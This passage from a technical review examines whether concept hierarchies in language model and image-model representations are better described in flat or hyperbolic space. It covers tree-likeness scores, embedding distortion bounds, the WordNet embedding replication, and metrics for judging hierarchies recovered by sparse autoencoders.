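On these numbers, the middle layers are about as far from a tree as the scale permits, and the final layer is much closer to one. The final layer was more tree-like in all ten models and for all four kinds of prompt. The atlas's tentative explanation is that middle layers must represent word identity, syntax, context and the task all at once, and the final layer compresses this into what the model needs to predict the next token.

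### The printed values are too high

Straight-line distances can't produce these scores, because no set of points in Euclidean space can have a $\delta$ above 0.293 times its diameter, regardless of the number of points or dimensions.

To see why, take any four points and let $p + q$ be the largest of the three sums, with $p \ge q$. Let $s$ be the second-largest sum. Ptolemy's inequality, which holds for any four points in Euclidean space, puts an upper limit on the product $pq$. It can't exceed the product of the two distances in the second sum plus the product of the two distances in the third. Two numbers with a given total have the largest product when they are equal, so each of these products is at most $s^2/4$. This gives $pq \le s^2/2$, or

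$$s \ge \sqrt{2pq}.$$

The triangle inequality gives a second limit. One can travel between the ends of $p$ through either of the other two points. The two detours together use all four distances in the smaller sums, which total at most $2s$. Each detour is at least $p$ long, so $s \ge p$. Combining the limits,

$$2\delta = p + q - s \;\le\; p + q - \max\bigl(p, \sqrt{2pq}\bigr).$$

The right-hand side increases with $q$, so it is largest when $q = p$, where it equals $(2 - \sqrt{2})\,p$. Since $p$ can't be greater than the diameter,

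$$\frac{\delta}{\text{diameter}} \le 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{2}} \approx 0.293 .$$

The square reaches this limit exactly.

The atlas defines its score with the undoubled formula and straight-line distances, but its middle-layer medians are more than three times the limit for that score. Its final-layer medians for the models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, which run from 0.405 to 0.694, also exceed the limit. Even the drops from the middle layers to the final layer in the table, which range from 0.32 to 0.45, are larger than the score's entire possible range. If the atlas doubled the score without saying so, the limit would be 0.586, which would allow some of the final-layer values but not the highest ones or any value near 0.995.

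The cause is unclear, because the paper doesn't link to its code. One possibility involves the first token of the prompt. In the middle layers of many language models, its activation is often far longer than those of the other tokens. Its distance to every other token is then almost equal to the diameter, and the distances between the other tokens are small by comparison. All three sums are nearly the same, so the correct score is close to 0.

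A programming error could turn this into a score close to 1. Programs often compute $\delta$ from Gromov products, which for two points $a$ and $b$ seen from a third point $w$ are defined as

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\bigl(d(a,w) + d(b,w) - d(a,b)\bigr).$$

The measure $\delta$ is a difference between two such products. If $w$ is the first token, whose vector is very long, each product is almost as large as the diameter, so a program that left out the subtraction would report a value just below 1. This is only a guess, but dropping the first token and recomputing the scores could test it. If it is right, the correct profile may be reversed, with middle layers that appear almost perfectly tree-like because of a single token.

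The depth profile is therefore best read as evidence that the distances change in some way between the middle and final layers, but it doesn't establish how tree-like either layer is. It also conflicts with the earlier measurements. In the workshop paper, embeddings were more tree-like than the final layer, while in the atlas, the final layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Base was more tree-like than its embeddings for three of the four kinds of prompt. For LLaMA3-8B, the workshop paper's final-layer scores are equivalent to about 0.12 or 0.13 without doubling, but the atlas gives 0.42 for the instruction-tuned version on mathematics problems.

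Comparisons between models at the same layer may still be informative if the unknown error affects them equally. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters made little difference, changing the pooled final-layer median by −0.029 in the base Qwen2.5 models and +0.035 in the mathematics models. Specialization made a larger difference. On programming prompts, the median was 0.676 for Qwen2.5-7B-Base and 0.438 for the version trained on code. In a follow-up on 50 of these prompts, the code model scored lower every time, and it scored lower on 45 of the 50 programs that the two models then wrote. This result is plausible because code has a nested structure. But the mathematics model scored higher than the base model on mathematics problems, which we wouldn't expect by the same reasoning.

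The choice of distance matters too. *Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States* found that straight-line distances between the representations of different prompts generally grow with depth. Dividing by the diameter corrects for growth that affects all distances equally, but not for a few vectors growing faster than the rest. The most useful check would be a comparison with a model with random weights. The atlas mentions such a control for one architecture and two kinds of prompt, but gives no numbers for it.

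Probes also suggest that the final layer can differ from earlier ones. On logic problems, *Hyperbolic Geometry of Reasoning* reports that hyperbolic probes worked well at every layer of DeepSeek-R1, while Euclidean probes got much worse at the last layer. Euclidean probes did not get worse in Qwen2.5, so the drop may depend on how the model was trained.

A more basic limitation is that the measurements of $\delta$ all use distances between the tokens of one prompt, such as "how", "many" and "children". Even a perfect tree over those tokens would reveal little about whether the model places dog below animal.

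### Word statistics and WordNet

Nava and Wyart looked at taxonomies directly. They started with how often words appear near each other in text, compared with how often they would if they were independent. If $P_i$ and $P_j$ are the frequencies of two words and $P_{ij}$ is the frequency with which they appear together, their measure is

$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_i P_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}\,(P_{ij} + P_i P_j)} .$$

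It is 0 for independent words and positive for words that attract each other. Averaged over many pairs, it fell steadily as the number of steps between the words in WordNet increased, and an exponential curve fitted well:

$$f(d) = 1.967\, e^{-1.235\,d} .$$

Word2vec, an older method for learning word vectors, produces vectors whose dot products approximate $M$. The curve therefore predicts how a taxonomy should look in vectors learned from word statistics alone.

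The prediction concerns principal components, the directions along which a set of vectors varies most. Nava and Wyart proved that if $M$ depends only on tree distance, is positive and falls with distance, then on a regular tree the components follow the branches from coarse to fine. The proof relies on the fact that swapping the two branches below any node leaves all the distances in the tree unchanged. Each component can therefore be chosen so that it either has the same value for all words at the same depth or contrasts the two branches below a single node. Splits higher in the tree involve more words, so they account for more of the variation.

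Their example has seven words. Organism is at the top, with plant and animal below it, flower and tree under plant, and bird and fish under animal. With the fitted curve, the first component has a variance of about 3.5 and varies only with depth. The second has a variance of 2.7 and separates plants from animals. On this second component, plant has a value of about 0.74, flower and tree have values of about 0.64, the three animal words have the corresponding negative values, and organism is at 0. Two more components, each with a variance of 1.8, separate flower from tree and bird from fish.

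To test this more widely, Nava and Wyart sampled up to 5,000 regular trees of 15 words below each of many WordNet concepts. They compared the leading components of the real vectors with the predicted components. In both word2vec and the unembeddings of Gemma 2B, the match was much better than when they shuffled the words. The match held with and without whitening, whereas the right angles that Park and colleagues found disappeared without whitening.

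Branches are therefore easy to tell apart in these vectors, but the distances between them are less informative. If dot products follow the curve exactly, two words $d$ steps apart have a squared distance of

$$2f(0) - 2f(d) = 3.934\,\bigl(1 - e^{-1.235\,d}\bigr).$$

| Steps apart in the tree | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Squared distance | 2.79 | 3.60 | 3.84 | 3.91 |

Moving from one step to two in the tree adds 0.81 to the distance, but moving from three to four adds only 0.07, and the distance never exceeds 3.93. Parents and children are noticeably closer than other pairs, while all pairs about three or more steps apart are almost equally distant. A small amount of noise would hide the difference between a distant cousin and an unrelated word. A hyperbolic layout fitted to these distances would therefore be based on good information about immediate relatives but little about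 the large-scale shape of the tree, which is easier to recover from the components.

The example also shows a weakness of $\delta$. Flower, plant, organism and animal form a chain in the tree, but their idealized distances give a score of 0.04, about twice the score for random vectors in 4,096 dimensions. By this measure, vectors that encode the taxonomy without noise look less tree-like than random ones.

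These results mostly favour dictionaries with linear atoms, because the splits between branches are ordinary directions in flat space, and word statistics can produce them without any curvature. But the proof applies to word2vec-style vectors, and the test on Gemma used the output vectors for single words, not the activations that an SAE describes. Nava and Wyart also left out ambiguous words and gave every word a single parent, which removes the cases that fit a tree least well. They selected their vocabulary from WordNet, the kind of material in which a tree is most likely to appear.

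### Concepts that lie on curves

Many concepts don't form a tree. Temperatures run from cold to hot, and the days of the week repeat. Bhalla and colleagues found concepts in Llama 3.1 8B arranged on manifolds, which are smooth curves or surfaces with few dimensions. For example, colours lie on a bowl-shaped surface, with hue varying around the bowl and lightness varying along another dimension.

A tree describes a circle, such as the days of the week, poorly. If it puts the weekdays on one branch and the weekend on another, Friday and Saturday end up far apart although they are neighbours. Distances can reveal this in simple cases. Seven equally spaced points on a circle have a $\delta$ of 0.20 times their diameter, about two-thirds of the Euclidean maximum. But temperatures arranged along a nearly straight curve would have a $\delta$ close to 0, so a low $\delta$ doesn't distinguish a scale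 from a taxonomy.

Manifolds can also look like hierarchies once an SAE has divided them up. Bhalla and colleagues describe two ways an SAE can represent a manifold. A few atoms can span the space that contains it, all active together, with their strengths giving the position of each point. Or many atoms can each cover a small region. In experiments on artificial manifolds, the SAEs came closest to the first arrangement when the number of active atoms was about right for the number of dimensions the manifolds needed. When more atoms were active, several redundantly covered the same points and each became less specific. On real models, Bhalla and colleagues found a mixture of the two.

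Tiling can produce the same pattern as feature splitting. A small dictionary might have one latent for temperature, and a larger one might have separate latents for freezing, mild and hot. A method that assigns parents would probably place these under the temperature latent, which is reasonable, but it would lose their order. It might also group them differently in another training run, since many different sets of tiles can cover the same manifold, as Bhalla and colleagues point out. To recover the whole manifold, they looked for groups of latents that tend to fire together or to exclude each other. On artificial data, this correctly identified which latents belonged to which manifold.

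These findings are compatible with those of Nava and Wyart, who suggest that a single word can have discrete attributes (such as singular or plural), continuous attributes (such as the season a month belongs to) and a position in a hierarchy. Words that share attributes appear together more often, and this same statistical mechanism produces parallelograms, circles or trees depending on the kind of attribute. The activation for "July" may contain both a position on a circle of months and a component for "month" as a kind of time period. A dictionary whose geometry suits only trees would describe the "month" component well but would describe the position on the circle badly.

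## How much flat space distorts a tree when dimensions are plentiful

The argument that hyperbolic space has more room for a tree's branches is strongest in two dimensions, but dictionaries work in flat space with thousands of dimensions. Flat space always distorts ordinary distances in a branching tree, though only mildly at the depth of real taxonomies, and it can represent the tree without distortion if we compare squared distances instead.

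### Two ways to score an embedding

An embedding gives each concept a point in space. For each pair of concepts, we can divide their distance in the embedding by the number of steps between them in the tree. Linial's *Finite Metric Spaces* defines the embedding's distortion as the largest of these ratios divided by the smallest. The distortion is 1 if the embedding preserves all the tree's distances up to an overall scale, and one badly placed pair is enough to raise it.

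Mean average precision (MAP) depends only on how each concept's neighbors are ranked by distance. Suppose the concepts related to dog are mammal and animal, and the three points nearest to dog are mammal, cat and animal, in that order. When we reach mammal, one out of one concept so far is related, and when we reach animal, two out of three are. The average precision for dog is the average of 1 and 2/3, or 0.83. MAP is the mean of this score over all concepts, and a perfect score is 1.

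An embedding can score well on one measure and badly on the other. In *Representation Tradeoffs for Hyperbolic Embeddings*, De Sa, Gu and colleagues (2018) used principal component analysis to embed an evolutionary tree with 344 nodes in 200 flat dimensions. The embedding had a perfect MAP of 1, but its distances were wrong by 75% on average.

### A parent with many children

The simplest tree that flat space distorts is a star, in which one parent has $m$ children. Each child is one step from the parent and two steps from its siblings. For an exact fit, the parent must be at the midpoint between every pair of children. Two children can be on opposite sides of the parent, but a third cannot be opposite both. Linial notes that the best arrangement for three puts them 120 degrees apart in a plane.

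For any $m$, the best arrangement puts the children at equal distances from the parent and as far from one another as possible. To see what this achieves, let $y_i$ be the vector from the parent to child $i$. Then

$$\sum_{i<j} \|y_i - y_j\|^2 = m\sum_i \|y_i\|^2 - \Bigl\|\sum_i y_i\Bigr\|^2 \le m \sum_i \|y_i\|^2 .$$

If no child is farther than $E$ from the parent and no two siblings are closer than $2c$, the left side is at least $2m(m-1)c^2$ and the right side is at most $m^2E^2$. The distortion is at least $E/c$, so

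$$\text{distortion} \ge \sqrt{\frac{2(m-1)}{m}} .$$

The symmetric arrangement reaches this value exactly, and adding more dimensions can't lower it.

| Children | Angle between siblings | Best distortion |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 180° | 1 |
| 3 | 120° | 1.155 |
| 10 | 96° | 1.342 |
| 100 | 90.6° | 1.407 |
| No limit | 90° | 1.414 |

When a concept has many subtypes, the best angle between their directions is almost a right angle. Random directions in a high-dimensional space are also nearly perpendicular, so they are close to the best arrangement possible in flat space.

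### Deeper trees

When a tree branches at every level, the distortion grows with depth, but slowly. Jean Bourgain proved that the best flat embedding of a complete binary tree of depth $k$ has a distortion of order $\sqrt{\log k}$, as *Trees and Markov convexity* (2007) recounts.

*Yet another short proof of Bourgain's distorsion estimate* (Kloeckner, 2013) shows where the logarithm comes from. Suppose an embedding never shrinks a distance and stretches distances by at most a factor $D$. Take a concept, one of its children and two grandchildren below that child. If both grandchildren were almost $2D$ from the concept, both paths would have to be almost straight, and the grandchildren would nearly coincide. That is impossible, because they are two steps apart in the tree and the embedding never shrinks distances, so at least one of them must be closer to the concept. Keeping one such grandchild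 below each child and dropping the generation in between leaves a binary tree half as deep with a slightly smaller $D$. A tree of depth $k$ allows about $\log_2 k$ of these reductions, and $D$ can never fall below 1, so the original $D$ must be large enough to allow for them all.

Kloeckner's lower bound on distortion is roughly $\sqrt{\log_2 k}/2.83$ for a tree of large depth $k$. The lowest possible distortion is 1, and the bound exceeds this only when the tree is more than 256 levels deep. It reaches 2 at about four billion levels. WordNet's noun chains are about 20 levels deep. The theorem rules out a perfect fit for ever deeper trees, but at WordNet's depth the star gives a stronger bound.

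The number of concepts has even less effect. Linial cites Jiří Matoušek's theorem that any tree with $n$ nodes fits into flat space with a distortion of order $\sqrt{\log \log n}$, and *Euclidean Embeddings of Acyclic Hypergraph Line Metrics* (2026) restates Bourgain's bound in the same form. Squaring the number of nouns in WordNet, from 82,115 to 6.7 billion, raises $\sqrt{\ln \ln n}$ only from 1.56 to 1.77.

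These results leave out constant factors, but a simple construction bounds the distortion for a tree 20 levels deep. Each link gets its own perpendicular axis, and a concept's coordinate is $\sqrt{i}$ on the axis of the $i$th link above it and zero on every other axis. Parents and children, which should be 1 apart, are then at most 1.32 apart. The most compressed distance is between two concepts at the bottom of the tree on different branches from the root, which are 20.5 apart when they should be 40. Multiplying the largest stretch by the largest compression gives a distortion of at most 2.6, however many children each concept has. De Sa and colleagues list 404 links for the best-connected concept in WordNet, so the star formula gives a minimum of 1.41. The best flat embedding of a tree with this depth and this many links at one concept therefore has a distortion between 1.41 and 2.6.

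### Hyperbolic space needs more digits

*Low Distortion Delaunay Embedding of Trees in Hyperbolic Plane* (Sarkar, 2011) proves that any finite tree fits into the hyperbolic plane with a distortion as close to 1 as desired. The construction places each concept's children in separate cones that open away from its parent. The direct route between two concepts is then shorter than the path through the tree by at most a fixed amount for each concept along that path, as with dog and cat in the Poincaré ball. Longer links therefore reduce the distortion. If each link is 11 times as long as the largest saving at a concept, the distortion is at most 1.1.

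Long links push specific concepts far from the centre. In the Poincaré ball, a point at distance $d$ from the centre lies within about $2e^{-d}$ of the edge, so the number of digits needed to record its position grows in proportion to $d$. Ordinary double-precision numbers can't represent a point more than about 37 from the centre. For WordNet, De Sa and colleagues needed links 22.9 long and 495 bits per coordinate to keep the distortion below 2, and links 126 long and 2,877 bits per coordinate to keep it below 1.1.

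Choosing different coordinates doesn't remove this need for precision. As De Sa and colleagues point out, the volume of a hyperbolic ball grows exponentially with its radius, so the number of bits needed to specify a position inside it grows in proportion to the radius. *Numerically Accurate Hyperbolic Embeddings Using Tiling-Based Models* (Yu and De Sa, 2019) avoids the large rounding errors by dividing the space into tiles and using integers to record which tile a point is in.

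Extra dimensions also reduce the number of bits needed per coordinate. De Sa and colleagues reached a MAP of 0.989 on WordNet with two dimensions, but needed almost 500 bits per coordinate. They report that ten dimensions would reduce this to 32 bits. More dimensions leave more room between the children of a concept, so the links can be shorter. This helps when concepts have many children but does little for long chains, because the number of bits grows in proportion to the longest path but only logarithmically with the number of children.

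### Squared distances fit exactly

Suppose instead that each link has its own axis and that a concept's vector has a 1 on the axis of every link between it and the root. If we add cat to the running example as a second child of mammal, the vectors are organism $(0,0,0,0)$, animal $(1,0,0,0)$, mammal $(1,1,0,0)$, dog $(1,1,1,0)$ and cat $(1,1,0,1)$.

| Pair | Steps in the tree | Squared distance | Ordinary distance |
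|---|---|---|---|
| Dog and mammal | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dog and animal | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Dog and cat | 2 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Dog and organism | 3 | 3 | 1.73 |

For any tree, the squared distances between concepts' vectors exactly match the distances in the tree. Two concepts' vectors differ by 1 in the coordinate for each link on the path between them and agree in all other coordinates, so by Pythagoras the squared distance equals the number of links on the path. *Phylogenetic trees and Euclidean embeddings* (2016) extends the construction to links of different lengths by using the square root of each length as the coordinate.

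The same vectors do badly on distortion, because ordinary distances grow only with the square root of the number of steps. In a tree where the most distant concepts are 40 steps apart, the distortion is $\sqrt{40}$, or 6.3. But squaring distances doesn't change their order, so MAP is perfect when it counts parents and children as related. This may explain why the evolutionary tree had a perfect MAP even though its distances were off by 75%. On a smaller test tree with 40 nodes, De Sa and colleagues report an average error of 0.496 for principal component analysis, and the squared-distance embedding would have 0.485.

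If every ancestor counts as related, the links need different lengths, because equal links put dog closer to cat than to organism. De Sa and colleagues solve this for hyperbolic embeddings by doubling the length of the links at each level. The same lengths work in flat space if they are treated as squared distances. With 1 for organism to animal, 2 for animal to mammal and 4 for each link below mammal, the squared distance is 7 from dog to organism and 8 from dog to cat.

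Park and colleagues' theory supplies part of this geometry, because its orthogonal refinements make squared distances add along a chain. An exact tree also needs the steps from a parent to its children to be perpendicular to each other, which their theorem doesn't guarantee. If the steps from mammal to dog and to cat had length 1 and pointed in opposite directions, the squared distance between dog and cat would be 4 instead of 2.

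*Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (2024) describes something similar in real activations. John Hewitt and Christopher Manning found a linear map of BERT's activations after which the squared distance between two words roughly equals the number of steps between them in the sentence's dependency tree. Chen and colleagues, whose Poincaré probe recovered more of these trees, suggested that Euclidean probes underestimate the structure because they can't model trees. But the tree of any sentence of up to 65 words fits exactly into the 64 flat dimensions of their main comparison. At least part of the difference must therefore have another cause, such as the difficulty of finding one linear map that works for every sentence.

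### What an exact fit costs

An exact fit requires one dimension per link. *Visualizing and Measuring the Geometry of BERT* (2019) proves that a tree with $n$ nodes fits exactly into $n - 1$ dimensions, and notes that all such embeddings of a tree have the same shape, so the links are always perpendicular and can't fit in fewer dimensions. WordNet's 82,115 nouns would need 82,114 dimensions, 40 times as many as Gemma-2B has.

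An approximate fit needs far fewer dimensions. If each link gets a random unit vector in 4,096 dimensions, the squared distance between two concepts is typically wrong by about 2%. Among all 3.4 billion pairs of WordNet nouns, the largest error would be about 14%. This is accurate enough to distinguish parents from grandparents, but not always 19 steps from 20. For a fixed percentage error, the required number of dimensions grows only with the logarithm of the number of concepts.

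Another way to measure distance in flat space is to add up the absolute differences between coordinates. For the vectors above, this gives the same tree distances without squaring. *Dimension reduction for finite trees in L_1* (Lee, de Mesmay and Moharrami, 2011) proved that, with this measure, any tree of $n$ nodes fits almost perfectly into a number of dimensions proportional to $\log n$. The measure depends on the choice of axes, so it would suit an SAE's latents better than raw activations. If an SAE had one latent for each link, with strength 1, adding up the absolute differences between two concepts' latents would give their distance in the tree.

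### The WordNet experiment and its replication

The experiment that did most to popularize hyperbolic embeddings seemed to show that adding dimensions to flat space hardly helps. In *Poincaré Embeddings for Learning Hierarchical Representations*, Maximilian Nickel and Douwe Kiela embedded WordNet's nouns using all 743,241 pairs of a noun and one of its ancestors, and measured how well distances in the embedding recovered these pairs. The flat embedding reached a mean average precision of 16.8% with 200 dimensions, while an embedding in the Poincaré ball, a model of hyperbolic space, reached 82.3% with five.

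Bansal and Benton (2021), in *Comparing Euclidean and Hyperbolic Embeddings on the WordNet Nouns Hypernymy Graph*, reran the experiment with Nickel and Kiela's released code. The table shows MAP as a percentage for each number of dimensions.

| Embedding | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 2017 | 2.4 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 14.0 | 16.2 | 16.8 |
| Flat, 2021 | 2.7 | 4.5 | 11.2 | 88.9 | 91.7 | 92.2 |
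| Flat, 2021, vectors no longer than 1 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 7.6 | 10.6 | 12.0 | 12.5 |
| Poincaré, 2017 | 82.3 | 85.1 | 85.5 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 87.0 |
| Poincaré, 2021 | 85.6 | 88.7 | 89.1 | 89.3 | 89.2 | 89.3 |
| Lorentz, 2021 | 87.4 | 88.6 | 89.5 | 89.3 | 89.4 | 89.4 |

In the replication, hyperbolic space was far better with 20 dimensions or fewer, the two geometries were about equal at 50, and flat space was better at 100 or more. Flat space also ranked true ancestors better among unrelated nouns, with an average rank of 1.8 at 50 dimensions, compared with 4.9 for hyperbolic space.

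The three rows for flat embeddings suggest why the original flat scores were so low. When asked about the discrepancy, Nickel and Kiela said they had used a form of regularization for the flat embeddings, and that turning it off worked better. Bansal and Benton suspected that it had kept every vector within a ball of radius 1, as the Poincaré model requires. When they added this limit, their scores came close to the original ones. With 100 dimensions, MAP rose to 38.3% when they raised the limit to 2, and to 92.3% when they raised it to 5. They leave it to Nickel and Kiela to confirm the explanation.

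The limit must have interfered with training, since it doesn't reduce what flat space can represent. Shrinking a good embedding to fit inside the ball leaves every ranking unchanged. The training loss gives each noun a weight of $e^{-d}$, where $d$ is its distance from the noun in question, and is lower when ancestors have more weight than unrelated nouns. For flat space, Nickel and Kiela used squared distance as $d$, which is at most 4 inside the ball, so an ancestor can have at most $e^4$, or about 55, times the weight of an unrelated noun. That isn't much when training compares the ancestor with 50 unrelated nouns at once, as it did in the replication. Hyperbolic embeddings don't have this problem because distances inside the Poincaré ball have no upper limit.

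The replication doesn't show that flat space is better overall. Nickel and Kiela's later paper on the Lorentz model reported a MAP of 92.8% with ten dimensions, slightly above the best flat score at 200. Bansal and Benton attribute the gap between that score and their own Lorentz results to a more thorough search for good training settings in that paper. They tested only how well the embeddings recovered pairs used in training. On pairs left out of training, the 2017 paper reports 49.0% for flat space and 85.5% for the Poincaré ball at 200 dimensions, and Bansal and Benton didn't rerun this test. The flat figure may be too low because its training settings weren't searched thoroughly enough.

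The 2017 paper's results on four networks of scientific co-authors were consistent with the replication. With ten dimensions, the Poincaré ball recovered the links much better than flat space. With 100, it led by at most 0.1 percentage points on three of the networks and by 3.1 on the fourth.

### Thousands of dimensions shared by many concepts

WordNet's nouns therefore need somewhere between 20 and 50 flat dimensions for this kind of ranking, and a language model has thousands. *Compact Geometric Representations of Hierarchies* (2026) uses 152 flat dimensions to retrieve, for every WordNet concept, all the matching concepts in the hierarchy and nothing else. An earlier handcrafted method found only 50.9% of the matches with 128 dimensions. The task comes from *Hierarchical Retrieval* (2025), which gives each concept one vector as a query and another as a possible answer and compares them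 by dot product. Unlike a distance, the score for two concepts can therefore change when the query and the answer swap roles.

But activations also encode features outside the taxonomy, such as grammar and topic. Suppose the activations for two words differ in 50 of these features, each with strength 1 and its own perpendicular direction. The squared distance is then 51 if the words are one step apart in the tree and 53 if they are three steps apart, so a small change in the other features would hide the difference. We would first have to find the directions that carry the taxonomy, as a probe does. Hyperbolic distances between whole activations would have the same problem.

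Features also interfere with each other. In 4,096 dimensions, reading one link of the tree while 15 other links and 100 unrelated features are active gives a typical error of about 0.17, against a signal of 1. A deep taxonomy adds to this interference because every ancestor is another active feature. Interference does limit flat dictionaries, but it comes from adding many features into one vector, and curving the dictionary wouldn't give the model's activations more dimensions.

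Some evidence suggests that curvature can still matter when flat space has enough room for a tree. *Hyperbolic Latent Geometry for Tree-Structured Prototype Networks*, published in 2026, trained classifiers whose classes form a tree and measured how often the five classes nearest to a given class included its siblings. This score fell from 0.221 with two dimensions to 0.142 with 64 for flat networks but barely changed for hyperbolic ones, leaving the hyperbolic networks about five percentage points ahead. However, the flat networks were 4 to 6 percentage points more accurate at classification. The comparison slightly favours the hyperbolic networks because it uses their best curvature at each size, but the result suggests that a trained network may not use the room that flat space offers.

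### Two-dimensional displays

Hyperbolic space has a large advantage in two dimensions, which is all a reader's screen has. If a concept's neighbours all lie within $E$ of it in a flat plane and no two are closer than $2c$, discs of radius $c$ around them can't overlap. Comparing areas then gives a distortion of at least $\sqrt{m} - 1$ for $m$ neighbours. For WordNet's best-connected concept, this lower bound is 19, compared with a distortion of 1.41 when dimensions are unlimited. Babilon, Matoušek and colleagues (2003) proved in *Low-Distortion Embeddings of Trees* that any tree of $n$ nodes with links of equal length can be embedded in the plane with distortion of order $\sqrt{n}$. Sarkar's construction brings the distortion close to 1 in a hyperbolic plane.

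How much of this advantage remains depends on the method. On the evolutionary tree, De Sa and colleagues found that two flat dimensions gave a MAP of 0.61 and a trained Poincaré embedding gave 0.72, while their version of Sarkar's construction gave a perfect 1. *Network geometry of the Drosophila brain* (2026) reports that a two-dimensional hyperbolic map of a fruit fly's neurons predicted connections almost perfectly on some measures, as did flat embeddings with 16 to 256 dimensions.

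A low-dimensional display doesn't have to use distance, though. *The Geometry of Meaning* (Anabalón, Garcés et al., 2025) represents WordNet's nouns in a flat spacetime with two dimensions of space and one of time. A concept's ancestors lie in its past light cone, the region from which a signal could have reached it, and its parent is the closest of them by the spacetime measure. The method recovered every chain of ancestors when each noun was limited to one parent. Nested intervals can record the order of any tree with two numbers per concept, which makes this result less surprising. The method also relies on differences in position too small for a reader to see, separating one parent from two at a scale of $10^{-6}$.

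Screens limit hyperbolic displays in a similar way. On a Poincaré disk with a radius of 500 pixels, a point one pixel from the edge is at a hyperbolic distance of only 6.9 from the centre. With links 22.9 long, as in De Sa and colleagues' WordNet embedding, even the root's children would merge with the edge. A readable picture needs much shorter links, which distort the tree more. An interactive display can avoid this trade-off by storing the exact positions and moving whichever concept the reader selects to the centre. This enlarges the concept's surroundings on the screen while preserving all hyperbolic distances.

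## How to judge a recovered concept tree

A dictionary's tree can be neat but wrong, and we can't detect this from reconstruction error or distortion. Suppose the tree places a dog latent below an animal latent. Reconstruction error doesn't test that link because it depends only on the sum of the atoms. Distortion doesn't test it either, because it measures how well an embedding fits a given tree. If we swapped "dog" and "table" in the tree before fitting the embedding, the distortion would be the same.

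An SAE that reconstructs its inputs better can even be worse at recovering a concept tree. Grandien and colleagues compared six kinds of SAE on embeddings of photographs. Matching pursuit left 6% of the variance unexplained, and the next best method left 11%. But the researchers found no parent-child links among the latents in the matching-pursuit dictionary.

### What a good hierarchy should satisfy

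Grandien and colleagues set out seven requirements for a hierarchy of general and specific concepts. Their scores need no human labels, so researchers can apply them to any dictionary that has a graph of parent-child links.

The most basic requirement is interpretability, meaning that each latent should stand for something a person can recognize. A rough substitute for this is how similar a latent's images are to one another, with more weight on images where it fires strongly. Abstractness requires a child to be more specific than its parent, so a link passes if the child's images are more alike than the parent's by the same measure. Sibling similarity requires the children of one parent to resemble each other.

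The remaining four requirements concern how parent and child latents activate. Suppose a dog latent has two children, corgi and poodle, with these invented activations on eight images.

| Image | Dog | Corgi | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| E | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| F | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| G | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Write $a_p$ for the parent's activation and $a_c$ for a child's. The scores are then as follows.

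| Score | Definition | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Activation implication | $P(a_p > 0 \mid a_c > 0)$ | 3/4 for corgi, 1 for poodle |
| Activation dominance | $P(a_p \ge a_c \mid a_p > 0,\ a_c > 0)$ | 2/3 for corgi, 1 for poodle |
| Frequent refinement | $P(\text{some } a_c > 0 \mid a_p > 0)$ | 4/6 |
| Conditional correlation | Rank correlation of $a_p$ with the largest $a_c$, over images with an active child | −0.9 |

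Image D lowers the implication score because the corgi latent fires and the dog latent doesn't, which is ordinary absorption. Image C lowers the dominance score because the corgi latent fires more strongly than the dog latent. Images F and G lower the refinement score, but this may be harmless because the images could show a breed that has no latent.

The correlation of −0.9 means that dog tends to fire more weakly as its children fire more strongly. Leaving out image D only changes it to −0.8, so the pattern doesn't depend on the one image where dog doesn't fire. Grandien and colleagues call this soft absorption, in which the parent still fires but a strong child suppresses it.

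However, a dictionary can recover a hierarchy correctly and still fail the dominance and correlation tests. In a linear dictionary, a latent gives the length of one component of the activation. If $u$ represents dog and $v$ represents what separates corgis from other dogs, then $3u + 2v$ passes the dominance test and $2u + 3v$ fails it, although "dog plus a refinement" describes both correctly. If the strengths of parent and child varied independently, a dictionary that recovered both perfectly would show a correlation of zero between them.

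Grandien and colleagues interpret activations as strength of evidence and expect these two requirements to hold only on average. In their example, a model shown an image of an egg can reasonably be surer of "egg" than of "chicken". A correlation near zero is therefore hard to interpret, and a clearly negative one is better evidence of soft absorption.

On ImageNet, a collection of photographs with a known class hierarchy, about 94% of links passed the abstractness test, and siblings had an average similarity of 0.86. Correct links therefore usually pass the abstractness test, but wrong links can pass too. For example, a link from vehicle to corgi passes if photographs of vehicles vary more than photographs of corgis.

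### Six SAEs on image encodings

The comparison uses only visual data. Grandien and colleagues trained SAEs on image embeddings from CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and from DINOv2, which learned from images alone. They also used activations from Gemma-4 E2B, a Google language model that accepts images. They gave it no text prompt and used only the activations at image-patch positions.

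The comparison included six designs, which were top-k, matching-pursuit and hierarchical (H-SAE) dictionaries, two Matryoshka SAEs, and EWG-SAE. One Matryoshka SAE nests dictionaries of increasing size, as Bussmann and colleagues did, and the other nests reconstructions that use increasing numbers of active latents. EWG-SAE puts latents into groups with different sparsity penalties. Each dictionary had about 6,100 atoms, and the evaluation kept at most 64 latents active per input.

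Only the H-SAE has built-in parent-child links. For the others, Grandien and colleagues linked a parent to a child if the parent was active for at least 90% of the child's total activation. They then removed very small groups, latents with implausibly many children, and direct links that a longer path made redundant. The table gives averages over three training runs on CLIP, with top-level concepts counted as the first level.

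| SAE | Variance unexplained | Latents in the graph | Parents | Latents at the third level or below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 11.0% | 2,120 | 225 | 80 |
| EWG-SAE | 13.6% | 974 | 168 | 3 |
| Matryoshka, nested dictionaries | 10.7% | 1,012 | 99 | 2 |
| Matryoshka, nested activity levels | 11.2% | 3,341 | 1,372 | 1,147 |
| H-SAE | 11.5% | 6,137 | 361 | 0 |
| Matching pursuit | 6.1% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

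Four of the six methods left between 10.7% and 11.5% of the variance unexplained, but their graphs differ greatly. Most are essentially two levels deep, and only the Matryoshka SAE with nested activity levels placed many latents at the third level or deeper.

The flat top-k SAE did surprisingly well. About a third of its latents entered the graph, and it scored high on abstractness and sibling similarity. But parent latents seldom fired together with any of their children, and when they did, their activation strengths were inconsistent. The SAE's high implication score means little, because the 90% rule had already selected links on nearly the same basis.

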